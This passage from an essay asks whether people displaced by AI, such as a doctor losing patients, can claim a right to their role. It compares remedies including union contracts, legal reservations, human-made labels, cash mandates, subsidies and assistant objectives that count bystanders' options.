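We can apply the same test to a rule that a doctor must sign every prescription an AI writes. The rule serves patients if she catches some dangerous mistakes, or if they want a person who has to answer for the decision. But if she signs 100,000 prescriptions without improving one, and nobody would hold her responsible for any of them, the rule only keeps her employed, and she is likely to notice this before anyone else does.

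The comparison with jurors and athletes is also limited by scale. An American federal court pays a juror $50 a day, usually for a few days, so jury service wouldn't replace a career. Sport pays a small number of people well, and most runners have another job. Rules can create roles that are in real demand, but there may not be enough good reasons for such rules to keep everyone in the role they want.

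Desmond's alternative is a right to something less than a job. The philosopher Kimberley Brownlee thinks that people have a basic "need to be needed", and so have a right to contribute to other people's lives. Desmond defends a similar right on different grounds, arguing that people can't have self-esteem or develop their abilities fully without chances to do things that benefit others. These contributions don't have to be paid. We admire good volunteers for the help they give, and being unpaid doesn't make that help less admirable.

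A right to contribute would be cheaper to provide than a right to paid work, and it would fit alongside a basic income. But someone must still have a need for the person to meet. If AI met most of those needs better, a government might be tempted to fake some. Desmond considers a society that tricks people into thinking worthless activities are valuable, and replies that people will always be able to tell fairly easily whether they are helping anyone. That is less certain now that software can imitate a grateful patient. Someone who spent ten years answering letters from people who didn't exist would have felt needed, but would be right to feel cheated.

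The right to contribute also wouldn't give the doctor her practice back. A government would have respected that right if she could teach first aid or visit lonely patients, even though she had wanted to practise medicine.

### What the doctor could still ask for

Some more modest claims don't require anyone to rely on her. People can have a right to fairness in how something is given out, even if nobody had to provide it. Marmor argues, for example, that nobody has a right to political power as such, but that once it exists, citizens may have a right to an equal share of it. Similarly, a hospital might have no duty to keep any human diagnosticians, but if it keeps ten, doctors can demand a fair chance at those posts and object if they all go to the director's friends.

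People can claim a fair procedure only where there is a decision for it to govern. When patients leave a doctor one at a time, there is no meeting the doctor could have been invited to, and it would be strange to ask each patient for a written explanation. But if an insurer decides to stop paying for visits to human doctors, a few identifiable people are closing an option for thousands. They can publish their reasons, listen to those who will lose by the decision, and correct their mistakes before it is too late. Doctors and patients could also ask for a share in making the decision.

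A share in the decision isn't a veto, because patients who prefer the AI service would also deserve a say and might outvote everyone else. But the fifth premise of the original argument was that nobody asks the people who bear the loss. Including them in the decision would answer that part of the complaint, even if the practice still closed.

Wall's farmer also has a good case for time to adjust. A claim to a vital option is stronger if the option is hard to give up, and having years to prepare usually makes that easier. Suppose a town pays the $60,000 yearly subsidy for ten years and announces at the start that it will then stop. A 58-year-old doctor can retire at 68 without changing profession. A student who hasn't started medical school can choose something else or knowingly take the risk. This costs the town $600,000 in total, whereas the total under a permanent claim would have no limit.

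A doctor of 40 does worst under this plan. She spent her twenties training, and at 50 she will be too young to retire and will find it harder to start again. She could reasonably ask for more help than either of the others, such as paid retraining. How much the town owes her also depends on what it led her to expect. If it urged her to train and promised that it would always need doctors, she could say it helped create the commitment it now asks her to give up. Her complaint would be weaker if she had trained after clear warnings, even though her interest in the work would be the same.

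None of these claims would keep a particular role open permanently, and they could be expensive. Elster's doubts also apply to the ten years of subsidy, since the doctor would know why her patients were still coming. But during those years she could try to find 600 people who wanted a human doctor even without the subsidy.

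## Norms and institutions that could keep roles open

Besides subsidies, people have tried other ways of protecting a threatened role or way of life, from church rules to union contracts. Four questions help compare them. Does the arrangement restore the kind of reliance the role needs? Who pays? Does it still work if some people, firms or countries refuse to join the agreement or later break it? And is the role still real, in that somebody else needs what the person does?

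A ten-year subsidy for the doctor would bring her patients back at the taxpayers' expense, and it would work even if no other town copied it. But it does badly on the last question, for the reason Elster gave.

### Communities that decide together

The Amish are the best-known example of people who choose their technology as a group. A church district usually has 20 to 40 households, and its members affirm the rules twice a year, before communion. Many districts let people ride in a neighbour's car but not own one, because a family that travels by horse has to live and worship near the rest of the church.

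Most Amish people also refuse commercial insurance. When a barn burns down, the owner needs the neighbours to help rebuild it, so they keep their role as helpers. A single family that gave up insurance in an ordinary suburb would have no neighbours committed to helping it rebuild.

About 400,000 Amish people now live in North America, and their numbers double roughly every 20 years. But their rules haven't kept most of them in farming. In the late 1960s, dairies told farmers around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, to install refrigerated tanks or lose their buyers, and the church accepted tanks that ran on diesel engines. Land there later became so expensive that many families turned to making furniture or sheds for outsiders. A community that decides what its members buy still can't make outsiders pay enough for its milk to support a small farm.

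Size is another limit. Four districts might supply the doctor with 600 patients, but they couldn't train her or run the hospital she refers people to. Amish schooling usually ends at about 14, and families go to ordinary hospitals for serious illnesses. Even if mathematicians agreed never to look at AI proofs, nobody outside the group would be waiting for their answers.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a society of separate communities. Each could impose rules that he thought no state may impose, as long as members joined freely and could leave. In such a society, the doctor could look for a town whose residents had all agreed to see human doctors. Nozick recognised that real communities affect one another, and that children must somehow learn what other lives are possible.

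Freedom to leave also exposes members to the temptation that ended the practice in the first place. Amish churches make leaving difficult, since many shun people who leave after baptism, and someone who left school at 14 has fewer jobs to choose from. Most young people join the church, but it is hard to tell how much this reflects devotion and how much the difficulty of leaving.

Patients could use a milder version. Suppose 600 of them each put down a $150 deposit, which they lose if they leave within the year. Leaving saves only $100, so none of them would gain by it. If the agreement starts only once 600 have signed, nobody risks a deposit on a practice that is about to close. But each patient would still prefer to be one of the 400 who didn't sign.

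### Hollywood contracts

Workers can make this kind of promise to each other through a union, and they can strike if employers won't agree to the terms. The Writers Guild of America went on strike on 2 May 2023, partly over AI, and reached a tentative deal with the studios on 24 September, according to Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

Under the terms in WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI can't count as a writer. A studio that gives someone an AI-generated screenplay to fix must treat that person as the screenplay's first writer, so it can't save money by paying only for a rewrite. The studio must also say which material came from AI. It can't force writers to use AI, but they may use it if the studio consents.

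Members ratified a new contract in April 2026 with 90% in favour (WGA, 2026). The contract keeps these protections until 1 May 2030 and requires studios to tell the union when they license scripts for training commercial AI systems.

This is good protection for a writer who wants to work without AI, because an employer can't make AI use a condition of the job. But it applies only once a studio has decided to hire someone, and no clause about AI can make a studio finance another series. In its summary of the 2026 deal, the WGA says that a contraction in the industry has reduced the number of jobs.

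Actors have had to deal with "synthetics", AI-generated performers that aren't copies of any real person. RedShark News reports that their union, SAG-AFTRA, regards its 2026 contract as a step beyond the consent and payment rules it won in 2023. Producers now state that they "do not intend" to put a synthetic in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value", according to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026). TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* reports that more than 91% of voting members approved the contract.

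The contract doesn't define "significant additional value." TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* explains that a producer must show an advantage over both a real actor in person and a digital replica of that actor. The comparison with a replica matters because a replica requires the actor's consent and earns the actor money. If the two sides can't agree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than an actor would have earned. The union's director expects the whole process to take about a month.

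Observers had expected the union to propose a simpler rule, the "Tilly Tax," named after the synthetic performer Tilly Norwood. It would have required producers who used a synthetic performer to pay an actor's full wage into a fund. Studio sources told TheWrap that the idea was a nonstarter.

Suppose an actor costs $100,000 and a synthetic performer costs $10,000. With the Tilly Tax, the synthetic performer would cost $110,000, and a producer would have no financial reason to use it. Under the actual contract, a producer who expects a 50% chance of paying $150,000 in damages has an expected cost of $85,000, which is still $15,000 less than hiring the actor. The contract would deter that producer only if a month's delay cost more than $15,000.

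The Directors Guild of America reported in June 2026 that its new agreement reaffirmed that members' work must be done by a person (DGA, 2026).

These contracts bind only the companies that sign them, so they don't cover someone who makes a film at home with AI or a foreign studio outside the agreements. If audiences are just as happy with those films, the contracts will protect human roles in a shrinking part of the industry. But if audiences want human actors, the contracts can stop studios from replacing them to save money before viewers have had much chance to object.

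### Dockworkers and automation

American dockworkers have tougher rules. The contract between the International Longshoremen's Association and the employers' alliance, USMX, bans fully automated terminals, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction". Read literally, that definition might not cover a terminal where one person pressed a start button. The detailed rules are harder to avoid. Employers may not use remotely operated cranes to unload ships. Each newly installed yard crane needs at least one operator while the terminal is serving ships and trucks at the same time, and that operator must control how the cargo moves.

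The union cannot permanently veto other new technology, but the employer must negotiate staffing with the local union, then go to a joint committee and finally to an arbitrator. An employer caught breaking the rules pays $10,000 a day, and dockworkers may stop work if it refuses to admit the violation.

The contract also guards against a shipping company escaping its obligations by selling its chassis, the wheeled frames that carry containers, to a firm outside the agreement. Until September 2030, the buyer must keep using the union members who repair the chassis. It must also put the same condition in any later sale.

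Nearly 99% of voting members of the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA) approved the contract in February 2025 (ILA, *Rank-and-File Members of International Longshoremen's Association At Atlantic and Gulf Coast Ports*, 2025). FreightWaves' *ILA members overwhelmingly approve new contract covering East, Gulf coast ports* reports that the contract covers 24,000 workers at 14 ports and raises their pay by 62% over six years. Employers pay first, but importers and shoppers probably bear some of the cost.

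Competition from other ports limits how long such rules can last. Fortune (2025) reports employers' complaints that American ports are falling behind Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore, and Day Pitney's *Experts Say Tentative Dockworkers Deal Strikes Balance* notes that several terminals on the US West Coast are already fully automated. But goods bound for Boston can't usefully be unloaded in Singapore, so dockworkers have more protection from distant rivals than illustrators do.

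It is also unclear how many jobs the limits save. *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), from the employers' group USMX, describes a terminal that nearly doubled its volume after installing modern yard cranes and went from about 600 workers a day to nearly 1,200. But this is a single terminal, chosen by the employers during a dispute, and some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports. Fortune raises the opposite possibility, that ports could keep every promise to current workers and still employ fewer people in the long run. The contract would then protect current dockworkers without keeping the role open for people who hoped to follow them.

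A staffing rule can also outlive its purpose. Firemen shovelled coal on steam locomotives, and American union contracts kept them on diesel locomotives, which don't burn coal. The unions argued that a second person made trains safer. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let railways phase out about 90% of firemen's jobs in freight and yard service. A crane operator who only watched a computer move containers would be in a similar position, so the rule about controlling the cargo matters.

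### Reserving a role by law

A law can bind firms that never signed a contract. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada as of 10 November 2026.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* dates from August 2025 and carries fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Its stated purpose is to protect people who seek therapy from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI. Therapists benefit too, but the case for the law doesn't depend on their wish to be needed. If AI therapy proved safer than human therapy, the same purpose would count against the ban.

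The Illinois law reserves therapy for human therapists, but it doesn't ensure that people will go to them. Sherer, Joseph and Johnson (2025), in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery*, point out that the law exempts peer support, religious counselling and self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy. They also warn that it "casts a wide net", so it may be hard to say which chatbots it covers. If people can still tell a general chatbot about their divorce every night, therapists could lose clients despite their exclusive right to provide therapy. The ban mostly harms people who can't afford a therapist and might have found a specialised chatbot useful.

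States also disagree. California legislators passed SB 903, which would have banned companies from advertising chatbots as therapy and limited the use of AI in formal care (Ibarra, 2026, *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*), but the governor vetoed it (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)*). Utah, by contrast, lets AI write some first prescriptions. Because people can reach a chatbot from anywhere, a state that reserves a role for humans may find it hard to enforce the rule against companies based elsewhere.

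### The right to reach a human

Some laws let AI do the work but give people a right to ask for a human. Spain passed a law in December 2025 that stops large companies from relying only on automated customer service, and gave them a year to comply. Since June 2026, European Union rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a human when a firm uses a chatbot to explain a contract.

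These rights protect customers better than they protect jobs. Suppose a company gets 100,000 calls a month and each agent can handle 600. It needs 167 agents if people answer every call. If AI answers all calls except those from the 3% of callers who insist on a person, the company needs only five. Customers who dislike chatbots can still reach a person, but the other 162 agents lose their jobs.

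Since 2018, the EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with legal or similarly important effects, such as refusing a loan. Where the law allows such decisions, people can usually ask for a human to step in. In 2023 the EU's highest court decided that a credit score can count as an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily, so a bank can't escape the rule just by having an employee pass on the score.

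Human review can still be a formality. ProPublica reported that over two months in 2022, doctors at the American insurer Cigna rejected more than 300,000 payment requests that a computer had flagged, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system sped up routine checks. The legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do the checking these policies expect of them.

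Regulators could test whether a reviewer's role is real. Airports already insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. An insurer could likewise mix known errors into the cases its doctors review and publish how many the doctors catch. If they catch almost none, they need more time or better information, or the insurer should stop telling patients that a doctor has checked their case.

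### Labels for human-made work

Labels restrict nobody and cost little. Since January 2025 the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, has let authors mark their books "Human Authored". China has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025, which helps buyers identify work made with AI.

A Fair Trade label can persuade some shoppers to pay more for coffee because of how it was produced, but many won't. Jens Hainmueller, Michael Hiscox and Sandra Sequeira tested the label in 26 American grocery stores and reported in 2015 that it raised sales of the two most popular bulk coffees by almost 10%. When they also raised the labelled coffees' prices by 8 or 9%, sales of the more expensive coffee held steady, but sales of the cheaper one fell by about 30%.

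A label for human work would probably divide buyers in a similar way, and help portrait painters more than illustrators of brochures.

Buyers must be able to trust labels that say a person made the work. Suppose a buyer values a human-made portrait at $300 and an AI-made one at $20, but nobody can tell them apart. If half of the portraits labelled as human-made are fakes, a labelled portrait is worth only $160 on average. A painter who needs $200 to cover their time will stop selling, even though buyers would pay $300 for a portrait they knew was genuine. In this example, the average value falls below $200 once fakes exceed about 36% of the labelled portraits.

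The Authors Guild relies largely on writers to tell the truth about whether they used AI. Chess organisers can check more reliably because they watch the players and scan them for devices. Neither method is practical for a cover letter. An employer who wants to know what an applicant can do without AI may learn more by setting a short problem in the interview, though this takes time and favours people who perform well under pressure.

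### Duties to keep a minority option open

People who prefer cash are another kind of hold-out. As more customers pay by card, shops have less reason to accept cash, and someone who has only cash can't buy lunch at a shop that stops taking it. Massachusetts has required shops to accept cash since 1978. New Jersey and several cities have adopted similar rules since 2019, and Norway strengthened its rule in October 2024, even though cash accounts for only a few per cent of payments in its shops.

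These laws don't require anybody else to use cash, so they still work when most people have switched to cards. Shops pay to count and guard the money, and probably pass some of the cost on to all their customers. In return, people without bank accounts can buy food, and everyone has another way to pay if the card network fails.

But a rule for shops is useless if people can't get cash. Since 2021, Sweden has required its largest banks to offer cash services, aiming for nearly everyone to live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw money. Protecting one option can mean supporting a whole system that only a few people use.

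Legislators may eventually decide that guaranteeing a service costs too much. Denmark used to guarantee postal deliveries across the country, but people were sending over 90% fewer letters than in 2000. Parliament ended the guarantee, and the national postal company delivered its last letters in December 2025. A private competitor still delivers letters.

A similar duty could help the doctor with the obstacles that colleagues and institutions create. The law could require laboratories to accept forms from doctors who don't use AI, insurers to pay for visits to them, and hospitals to provide records short enough for a person to read. This would address Illich's worry that people could lose the ability to do something because everything around it had changed. But it wouldn't bring her any patients. She would also be a poor backup after ten years without seeing any, whereas a banknote still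 works after ten years in a drawer.

### Taxes and subsidies

A tax like the one Falk and Tsoukalas propose can slow automation, and the government must then decide how to spend the revenue. American shipping companies have paid a private version of such a tax since 1960, a royalty of $1 per ton on containers that union members don't pack or unpack. Under the USMX contract, this royalty and a similar one from 1977 supplement dockworkers' wages, and other royalties pay for benefits such as healthcare. The royalties compensate workers for tasks they no longer do, but they don't create a need for workers to do those tasks.

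In 1942, the American musicians' union stopped its members from making records because recordings were replacing live musicians on radio and in dance halls. Record companies eventually agreed to pay a royalty into a fund that hired musicians to play free concerts, and a successor to that fund still operates. The concerts gave musicians an income and an audience that came because it wanted to hear the music.

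Governments can also pay for trainees, whom Ide's model suggests employers will undervalue. But after Britain began taxing large employers in 2017 to fund apprenticeships, the number of people starting one in England fell from about 495,000 to 376,000 in a year, and employers used much of the money to train staff they already had. A subsidy meant to keep a profession open would have to go to beginners and require that they spend time on real cases with an experienced colleague.

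The doctor's patients might not need government intervention. Suppose the practice charges a $60 standby fee to each of the 400 patients who mostly use the AI service, and splits the money among the 600 who stay. Each person who switches saves $100 and pays $60, so gains $40, and each person who stays gets a $40 discount. Everyone is better off than before the AI service arrived, and no one would gain by changing groups.

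Like the membership fees some American doctors charge, this works only if the practice turns away people who wait until they are ill to pay. Many doctors would find it hard to refuse a frightened neighbour who hadn't paid the $60.

### AI assistants that count other people's options

Developers could also try to make AI assistants consider the people their help affects. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an assistant that only tries to satisfy its user may gradually leave people with fewer worthwhile options. They propose adding a separate term to its objective:

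K = Σ U × f

The sum covers every goal of every person affected. Here f is the value of a goal after the assistant acts, which depends on how good and how achievable the goal is. The multiplier U is 1 if that value stayed the same or rose, and a penalty factor ζ if it fell. The assistant picks the action with the highest total of K and the user's expected approval.

Suppose three goals are worth 10 each, and an action would raise one to 25 and cut another to 4. A simple sum rises from 30 to 39, so the action looks good. If ζ is −3, the damaged goal counts as −12 and the total falls from 30 to 23, so by this measure the assistant should not take the action.

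The formula fails in the case the doctor cares about most. If her practice closes, the value of that goal falls to zero, and ζ times zero is zero, so the total would be 35 and the action would look good again. Subtracting a penalty based on how much value each goal lost would fix this. With a penalty of twice the loss, the total after a closure would be 15.

Finding the numbers is harder. Mitelut and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation takes a lot of computation and that an assistant can't know most other people's goals. As a practical substitute, they suggest checking actions against basic rights, such as those in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The declaration includes a right to work and to free choice of employment, but an assistant can't tell from it whether one cancelled appointment violates that right.

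They also ran simple simulations of a person choosing 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. An AI recommended whichever option it estimated to be best and slightly raised that option's value. Its influence was 1/200 as large as the random changes from other sources, yet the person ended up choosing one option almost every time. A fixed limit on how far the AI could shift values kept the choices more varied. The simulations model one person's changing preferences, so they don't show what happens when other people stop relying on someone.

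The grid simulations by Yang and colleagues did include a bystander. The user and the bystander each earned a reward for reaching a goal, and neither had to fail for the other to succeed. The researchers measured a person's power by how much the person's next move affected where they would be three steps later. In symbols,

E = Σₐ (1/n) Σₛ P(s|a) log [P(s|a) / P(s)]

where n is the number of possible moves, P(s|a) is the chance of ending up in square s after starting with move a, and P(s) is the average of that chance over all the moves. A program estimated these chances by trying each first move many times and then letting everyone move at random.

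For example, if a person takes one step and the four possible moves lead to four different squares, E is 2 bits. If walls make two of the moves lead to one square and the other two lead to another, E is 1 bit. If the person is boxed in and stays in place whatever they do, E is 0.

In a separate early test with 110 layouts, an assistant that maximised the user's power reduced the bystander's power in 106 of them. The layouts were variations on a task in which each person had to collect a key before reaching the goal, so the figure doesn't measure how often assistants harm bystanders in general. The researchers then trained an assistant to maximise the sum of both people's power. The bystander's power rose in 52% of the 106 layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest. Across all 106, the bystander earned more reward and the user earned less.

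An assistant can learn to stop blocking a bystander, but its user loses some benefit as a result. Yang and colleagues gave the user and the bystander equal weight, and say there is no agreed way to choose the weights. Their method also requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which is unrealistic in a city.

A more basic difference from a labour market is that nobody on the grid hires the bystander, learns from her or decides to do without her. If the doctor's patients left, she could still walk into every room of her clinic, so her power score would not change. If researchers added outcomes such as whether a patient recovers because of her treatment, the score would fall when the patients left. But to protect that score, an assistant would have to talk patients out of a service they preferred.

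The practice with 1,000 patients also shows why no assistant can solve this alone. If one patient's assistant counted everybody's losses and treated every possible number of other departures as equally likely, it would weigh her $100 gain against an expected cost of $200 and advise her to stay. If every assistant gave that advice, nobody would switch, and the patients would miss the $40,000 they could gain if 400 of them switched.

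One company advising all 1,000 patients could send 400 to the AI service and 600 to the doctor, perhaps according to medical need. That would give the company great influence over who gets which kind of care. Patients might also object to an assistant that put their neighbours' interests ahead of their own, and they could easily switch to a rival's assistant that didn't.

### Matching the remedy to the role

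The best remedy depends on whether a role has lost its trainees, its audience, or something else. A label, for example, won't bring back trainees.

| What the role needs | Arrangements that could help | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | Deposits, standby fees or a reserved role | Deposits and fees need enough willing clients, and a reserved role can raise costs for people who would prefer AI |
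| Colleagues | Union contracts, and duties to accept work done without AI | Firms elsewhere may not be bound by them |
| Learners | Subsidies for beginners who work beside experts | Employers may spend the money on existing staff |
| An audience that responds | Trusted labels, funded performances, and contests that ban AI | They work only if people want to watch or read human work |
| Signals that others believe | Interviews, supervised tests and other ways to see a person work | They take time and can exclude people who need AI's help |
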